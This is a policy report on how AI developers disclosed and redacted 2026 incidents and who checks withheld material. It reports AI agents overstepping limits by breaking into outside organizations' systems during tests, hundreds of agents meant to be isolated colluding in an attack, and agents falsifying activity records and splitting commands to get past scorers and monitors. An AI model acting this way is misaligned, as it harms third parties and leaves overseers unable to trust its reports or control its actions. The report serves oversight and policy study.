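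Google's case is different because the company knew about the incident and chose not to announce it. In May, Gemini got into the websites of three real companies during a cybersecurity test run by an outside firm, Irregular. The public learned of it in September, 111 to 141 days later, after the Wall Street Journal approached Google. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the few AI labs not to have disclosed a security lapse.

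In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. The test had taken place about four months earlier, so they may be counting from the day Google found out, which would then have been in July.

Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) cites The Verge as reporting that Irregular also had a role in similar incidents involving Meta and OpenAI. If those incidents happened after the Gemini test, a private warning between the companies might have prevented them. Because the warning would not have needed to be public, this is a better argument for sharing near misses within the industry than for a public register.

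### An investigation by invitation

According to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked, and OpenAI confirmed its role five days later. After that slow start, OpenAI was unusually open. It published a technical report, described related incidents at the Black Hat security conference and let outsiders examine its records.

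The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. The visit was planned for two days, but after they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and later about gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work.

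METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had too much material to read in the time available, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

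METR took no payment but used, by its own estimate, about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigators could cover. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, earlier incidents during training, and a later compromise of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work.

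The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the Medicare breach by about a week. OpenAI's security team had recorded that breach by 12 August. The METR team was back on site on 15 August, more than three weeks before Services Australia received its email, but its task was to study the Hugging Face attack. Whether or not anyone at OpenAI thought to mention Medicare, the investigators had no reason under their terms to look for it.

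METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. An investigator who needs a company's permission to see its files shares some of the company's worries about candor. METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they admit that this affected some of their judgments in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their findings.

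### What the EU's regulator received

OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer reporting an incident to a regulator with the power to demand more. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information.

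The request to Anthropic concerns another incident from the summer, in which a Claude model got into the systems of three outside organizations during testing. Anthropic disclosed the incident in July and had published a detailed account of it, but in late September it had not named the organizations, so their customers couldn't tell whether the incident affected them.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, revealed the requests in October. They covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Three months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still asking whether the breaches had hit any organizations based in the EU. The delay was partly because the office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August.

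The Commission hadn't formally opened an investigation by early December, though Fischer and Presta describe the requests as one. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

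It is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful, noting that the attack caused no death, injury, infrastructure failure, breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The AI Act also exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing.

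Read narrowly, the European duty would be almost as limited as California's. The AI Office could still ask questions after a voluntary report, which the Office of Emergency Services has no power to do.

### Why the state laws required so little

The three state laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, and Fischer and Presta write that "no breakout so far has clearly met that bar." By "breakout" they mean a case in which an agent escaped a test or broke into an outside system. Their finding holds up fairly well for all five incidents here.

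Nobody died or was injured in any of the five incidents, which rules out both loss of control and the theft or alteration of model weights, since those categories require death or injury. No catastrophic risk materialized either. The remaining category is deception of the developer, the only one that doesn't require harm.

The Hugging Face attack comes closest. Agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill that wasn't designed to provoke deception. A strict official could argue that they had deceived their developer to get around monitoring, and that 700 agents attacking an outside company without being told to showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

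OpenAI has good arguments that the incident fell below the reporting threshold. The agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer into passing them, and they were wrong about what it checked. The falsifications were also minor. An official of California's Office of Emergency Services also put the incident below the threshold at the legislative hearing that Mission Local covered. But the question is close enough that the word "clearly" matters in Fischer and Presta's sentence, and it was up to OpenAI to judge first whether to report the incident.

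California's confidential channel was hardly tested in 2026, because the law probably didn't require a report in any of these cases, so it would be unfair to conclude that confidential reporting to the states failed. The New York and Illinois laws would have made little difference, since they shorten the deadline without changing which incidents must be reported. A government that wanted reports of events like these would have to drop the injury requirement, as the FRONTIER Act would.

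### Why the companies waited

OpenAI says it delayed telling the Australian agencies about the Medicare incident so that it could finish investigating and give them a full account. That reason has some merit, because a company that reports too early may name the wrong system or alarm people about data its model never touched. But to start repairs, Services Australia only needed to know which portal had the weakness, and OpenAI could have told it that by phone in August.

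Waiting didn't produce a complete account either. On 29 September OpenAI named three more bodies its models had accessed: the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics, the Victorian Department of Health and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Three days later it disclosed access to another agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). An early notice with later corrections would have given the agencies the same information sooner.

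OpenAI accepted much of this. "We should have shared preliminary findings sooner," it wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologized again to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying "That should not have happened" about the access to government websites.

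The company also had its own threshold for disclosure. It said its agent's activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare fell below that threshold because it "seemed consistent with public access". But according to Information Age, the agent had tried and failed to reach non-public medical data there. Officials might well have wanted to know about the failed attempt, especially since the same agent succeeded at the next site it tried.

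Google made a similar judgment. It kept quiet because it didn't regard the Gemini incident as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Google said Gemini had mistaken the three websites for part of the test and stopped when it identified the error. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had "acted appropriately".

That distinction is useful to researchers, who need to know whether a model misunderstood its task or ignored it. It matters much less to the three companies, which want to know that their systems can be breached, even if the model did it by mistake. When the developer decides what kind of event to disclose, it will naturally use the categories it cares about.

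Anthropic's silence about the false tip was more excusable, since it didn't know about the tip for most of that time. Neither a promise of confidentiality nor a threat of publicity would have made it report an event it hadn't found. In such cases, a useful rule would require companies to check, within a few weeks, what their agents had done on the live internet.

### What each side can claim

Supporters of a public register can point out how much public disclosure depended on luck. The Gemini story came out only because a newspaper reported it, and the account of Canberra's own delays only because a senator asked for the papers. No law guaranteed that the public would learn of any of the five incidents. If Hugging Face had preferred to avoid embarrassment, OpenAI might have taken longer to confirm what its agents had done, and outsiders might never have seen the records.

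Publicity may also have helped uncover other incidents. OpenAI began the review that found the Medicare breach after the Hugging Face attack had become its best-known failure. It would probably have reviewed its records anyway after an attack on that scale, but a company under public scrutiny has a stronger reason to keep looking.

OpenAI and Anthropic continued to disclose incidents despite the reaction in Australia. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. About a week later, OpenAI disclosed another agency, and the week after that, Anthropic published its account of the visa applications and the false tip. Both companies were under heavy pressure by then and may have feared a leak more than a lawsuit. Nobody knows what other firms chose not to disclose.

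Supporters of confidentiality have a good argument for keeping a flaw private until it is repaired. If OpenAI had published its findings on 12 August without telling Services Australia, anyone could have tried the same thing on a portal that was still open. The agency had begun repairs by 14 September, and by the time of Albanese's announcement it had closed the portal and moved the data. A short private period was sensible, but it was a mistake to leave the agency uninformed for most of it.

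The METR investigation also partly supports them. OpenAI showed three outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts that it would be unlikely to have posted online. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, while the public version could quote only thirty directly. A mixed regime would also let trusted readers see more than the public, but here OpenAI chose the readers.

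Supporters of confidentiality can also object to the sample. If a developer privately warned an agency in 2026 and the agency fixed the problem without mentioning it, the case wouldn't appear in any table. The tens of thousands of internal incidents that Axios reported may include some of these successes, or many events that no outsider heard about. The five known cases therefore aren't enough to determine how often private channels work.

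The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about whether detailed publication is dangerous. METR published a long account of how the agents organized themselves, OpenAI published a technical report, and Anthropic published accounts of its own incidents. Nobody appears to have traced a later attack to any of these publications. METR's stated reasons for particular cuts concern OpenAI's intellectual property, which suggests that security required fewer omissions than one might expect.

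This evidence is encouraging, but only a few months had passed by December, and an attacker who learned something from a report would have no reason to admit it. The companies also controlled what they released. OpenAI reviewed METR's text before publication, which came more than six weeks after the attack ended. The experience supports careful publication after an incident is over, but it doesn't show that officials could safely post every report on the day they receive it.

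The Medicare case came close to a mixed regime by accident, with private notice first, then a public announcement, and documents later. If the staged release described earlier had applied from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard within days. A public summary naming OpenAI and the portal would have been due by 11 September, 13 days before Albanese spoke. The full account would have followed by 10 November unless officials had granted an extension.

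The public timetable would have changed by only about two weeks, but the agency would have gained most of a month to repair its portal and look for other intrusions. It also wouldn't have learned about the breach from a public inbox.

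## Who checks what has been withheld

When a company redacts a paragraph, readers usually can't tell whether the company had a good reason, because that depends on what the paragraph said. They have to rely on someone who has seen the whole document. In 2026 that was often METR, whose investigators had studied the Hugging Face attack on terms OpenAI set.

A good checker would have access to the full record, independence from whoever made the cuts, enough technical knowledge to understand what was removed, and the freedom to criticize the cuts in public, but none of the obvious candidates has all four.

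| Checker | Access | Independence | Competence | Freedom to speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything it has recorded | None | Highest | Complete, but it has little reason to criticize itself |
| The agency that receives the report | A short statement in California; the EU's AI Office can demand more | Good, unless its own conduct is in question | Uneven, with few specialists | Limited by confidentiality rules |
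| Legislators | Mostly what officials send them | Good, though companies lobby them | Low without expert staff | High |
| Courts | Can order a party to hand over documents | Highest | Low, but judges can appoint experts | Judges publish their reasons |
| Licensed auditors, under the FRONTIER Act | A legal right to records, staff and systems | The company hires them | A condition of the license | They report to officials; the company publishes a redacted copy |
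| Outside evaluators such as METR | Whatever the company grants | They depend on the company's goodwill | High | Set by agreement with the company |
| Vetted researchers, under the EU's Digital Services Act | Data that a regulator approves for one project | They must have no commercial interest | High in their own field | They must publish their results |

Companies know their own records best, but they still miss incidents. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had got into outside organizations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, dating from January, that was in that set. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing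 else as serious. No outsider could have run that search, but Anthropic might not have noticed the gap so soon if it hadn't been preparing to show its records to METR.

An agency is independent of the company but may have its own reputation to protect. The FDA kept device reports out of its public database, and Services Australia left a warning unread for a day and a half, so officials at both had reasons to prefer that files stay confidential. An agency also can't check a report against records it has never seen. If Calder sent California two bland sentences about its agent, the state would have nothing to compare them with.

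Legislators can speak most freely because the US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say in debate. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the classified Pentagon Papers aloud at a subcommittee hearing. This freedom may also make officials reluctant to share secrets with legislators. Under Representative Moran's bill, ten congressional leaders would be told of each incident, but few of them would know whether a command log was dangerous to publish.

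Courts have the best procedure. When someone sues under the federal Freedom of Information Act, the agency has to justify what it withheld, usually by giving the judge an itemized list of the withheld passages with the reason for each. The judge can also read the originals in private. But this works only where the law requires a reason for each passage. SB 53 exempts the whole incident report, so a California judge would only have to decide whether the document was an incident report, not whether Calder's five-day delay in noticing the problem needed to be secret.

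### The FRONTIER Act's rules on redaction

California already requires companies to describe what they cut from their published safety documents and to keep the full text for five years. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the regulator would also receive an unredacted copy, and officials could have some of the cuts reviewed.

The rules cover the documents that developers post online, with somewhat different terms for the outside assessments that very large developers must undergo. They wouldn't apply to incident reports, because the bill doesn't require anyone to publish any part of them.

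| | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and yearly compliance audits | Outside assessments of very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same, except that privacy replaces compliance with other laws |
| Limit on each cut | It must serve one of the grounds | It must be "reasonably necessary" to protect one of them |
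| What readers get | A description of the cut and a justification | The same |
| What officials get | The company sends an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the system | The assessor sends the full report to the Under Secretary; federal officials can also demand the supporting material |
| How long the full text must survive | Five years from publication; longer for audit reports | Five years from the assessment |
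| Review of overbroad cuts | None specified | Within 30 days of an official's request |

Suppose Calder were large enough to need these assessments, and its assessor's report described the March incident. Calder publishes the report with three passages blacked out: how the agent split its commands, which monitor missed them, and how long Calder took to notice. Beside each it writes "removed to protect risk-prevention mechanisms". That is a fair reason to remove the first passage, and the second until the other two developers have patched the same monitor, but not the third. Readers see the same reason given for all three.

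The Under Secretary, who has the full report, could spot an impermissible cut, as could the US Attorney General or a state attorney general who had opted in to the system. Any of them could request a review. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether the cut was permissible, reading the original in private if necessary, even if the Under Secretary had requested the review.

The bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to publish the decision, and it doesn't explicitly require the company to post a corrected version. But a company that publishes a report with cuts the bill doesn't allow is breaking the publication rule, and the penalty is up to $1 million a day, so Calder would probably restore the passage.

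No member of the public can start a review. The man whose ventilator failed can't request one, and neither can a journalist or the other developers that license the monitor. They can't use a records request instead, because the bill exempts assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act. At most, they could write to an official who can request a review and hope that the official does.

This is a serious weakness, because the people most likely to notice an omission are those who already know some of the facts. CalMatters could challenge California's claim to have no high-risk AI because it had seen other documents that contradicted the claim. Under the FRONTIER Act, a reporter in that position could publish a story but couldn't make anyone check the redacted text.

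Letting the public ask for reviews wouldn't create much work. Each very large developer would publish at least two assessments a year, so five developers would produce ten or so. The Under Secretary could reject requests that gave no specific reason for suspicion and answer each of the others in one published paragraph.

The rules for compliance audits are also muddled. Under one clause, federal officials who ask for an audit report get only a redacted copy, but another requires the company to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The 30-day review covers only the assessments, so there is no set procedure for dealing with a company that redacts too much of an audit report, though the Under Secretary can write regulations on how companies must justify their redactions.

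### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has gone further than any law requires in letting outsiders compare its public and private reports, so its August 2026 risk report is a good test of whether outside checking works.

The public version was 186 pages long. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and had admitted to an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses. One of the main claims listed in the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company would be likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. A long appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its models' work inside the company.

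Someone who read only this version would probably have concluded that the risk was low and that Anthropic's monitoring was a major reason. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was fairly reassured, but he assumed that the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst information, which an outside reader had no way to check.

METR had read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect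 a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So the public reader would have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. The reason matters for the next model. Monitoring that keeps the risk low now may keep doing so for a while, but an argument that the risk is low because the models are limited weakens with each more capable model.

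Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples. A description of misbehavior that a monitor missed could help an attacker, and perhaps a future model that learned from it. The examples would also fit the FRONTIER Act's "risk-prevention mechanisms" ground for withholding almost perfectly. But the judgment that the monitoring was weaker than it looked was safe to publish, and an outsider had to publish it, 67 days after the risk report came out.

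Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report, so they relied on examples Anthropic had chosen to write down. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication review, but readers have only METR's account of this.

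Outsiders probably learn more about a company's internal monitoring by testing it than they could from any redacted report. METR's *Updates* page describes a staff member who spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In the autumn, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These exercises covered only the systems that the testers could reach.

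METR's earlier reviews had found smaller problems too. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted text and judged the redactions on four criteria, including how much they covered and whether Anthropic had justified them. Its May 2026 review of the company's previous risk report concerned the danger of AI automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too loosely worded to be strong evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

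### More access, more black ink

In November METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the result was much less satisfying for readers. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* by the consultant Brinsa (2026), METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and interviews with researchers over eleven weeks, but didn't try the unreleased models itself.

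Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on those grounds but admitted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

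The October reviewers published everything they wrote, but they had seen little. The November team was shown a great deal and could publish only part of it. This trade-off may be hard to avoid, because a company will show outsiders more if it can control what they publish, and the most informative evidence is often what a rival would most like to have.

The study also found that the public and private versions of the August report differed on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, the central estimate was just below a doubling, and Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it would have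 left readers much surer than Anthropic was that the pace had not doubled.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR couldn't show its evidence, but it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly stated that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Any law on redactions could require such a statement from whoever has read the full text. The statement would reveal nothing to an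 attacker and would help readers judge how much to trust the rest.

The stated terms have since improved. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that the team has six members, who have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over the team's publications and can demand cuts only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

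That last right is the most valuable, and it was new. In the November assessment, Anthropic could still cut any non-public information, so nobody has yet seen how narrow the new categories are in practice.

### Dependence, staffing and leaks

Critics doubt that METR can be a real check on a company that controls its access. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' employees. SE Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify auditors with ties like these.

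METR's record is partly reassuring. It said publicly that two of Anthropic's risk reports didn't prove what they were meant to prove, and Anthropic kept inviting it back. But a checker who depends on invitations may soften its harsher judgments without anyone noticing, as METR's own investigators partly acknowledged about their work on OpenAI. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but the comparison is too favorable because banks, unlike Anthropic, can't dismiss their examiners.

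A legal right of access would let outside assessors check what companies withhold. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to give licensed assessors unredacted records and access to staff and systems. If a company limited that access in any important way, the assessor would have to say so in the report. The assessor would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit them first.

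The developer would still choose its assessor and might look for a lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules, licenses that the Under Secretary can revoke, and a yearly study of the assessors' independence by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. It would be simpler for the Under Secretary to assign an assessor to each company.

Agencies may not have enough skilled people to do any of this. People who understand frontier models are scarce, and they move between employers. Two contributors to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues moved to Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has since joined OpenAI. Funding also goes to groups outside government, such as METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, roughly seven times the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget.

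Checking a redaction takes far less work than investigating an incident. The official has the full text, a marked-up copy and the company's stated reason, and has to decide whether that reason applies to the redacted text. Two or three specialists could handle ten assessments a year and ask an outside evaluator about the hard ones. A shortage of staff is a better argument against asking officials to write a full public account of every incident than against asking them to check redactions.

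The objection about leaks is that every additional reader is another person who could be hacked, bribed or tricked. METR, for example, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but a group that holds several companies' secrets is an obvious target.

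Restricting how outsiders handle documents can reduce the danger. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require compliance auditors to read documents on the premises and would let them restrict copying and note-taking. METR's team at Anthropic works on company laptops, which should keep most of the material on the company's systems. A handful of outside readers also adds little risk at a company where many employees can already open the same files. The objection is stronger for the few documents that would be dangerous no matter who had them, such as a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen. One cleared official and one cleared expert may be enough to review those.

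### Researchers who can apply to a regulator

Academics who want to read company data usually have to ask the company. The EU's Digital Services Act gives them another way to get data from social networks, online marketplaces and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A researcher applies to a national regulator, normally in the country where the platform has its European base. The researcher must belong to a research organization, have no commercial interest in the work, disclose who is funding it, show that they can keep the data secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The project must concern the large-scale risks that the law makes platforms assess, such as illegal content or harm to children, or how well platforms are dealing with those risks.

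If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request. A company can therefore raise the same concerns that frontier developers raise about incident reports, but the regulator decides.

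The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, so researchers have been able to apply for just over a year. A regulator can take up to 80 working days, about 16 weeks, to decide before any data is shared, and there are probably few finished studies so far. The EU has enforced the law's simpler rule on access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted such data.

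The system covers frontier developers only if they run a large enough platform or search engine. It also serves research projects, so a researcher who only wanted to know whether a particular redaction was justified might struggle to fit that question into an application. But the system wouldn't be hard to adapt. A state could let vetted researchers apply to read incident reports in a secure room, let the developer object to particular passages, and require the researchers to publish their conclusions.

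A researcher who read reports from Calder and the two other developers could notice that all three had licensed the same faulty monitor, which the companies themselves might not know. California couldn't make this kind of comparison possible today, because the short statements that SB 53 requires would contain too little information.
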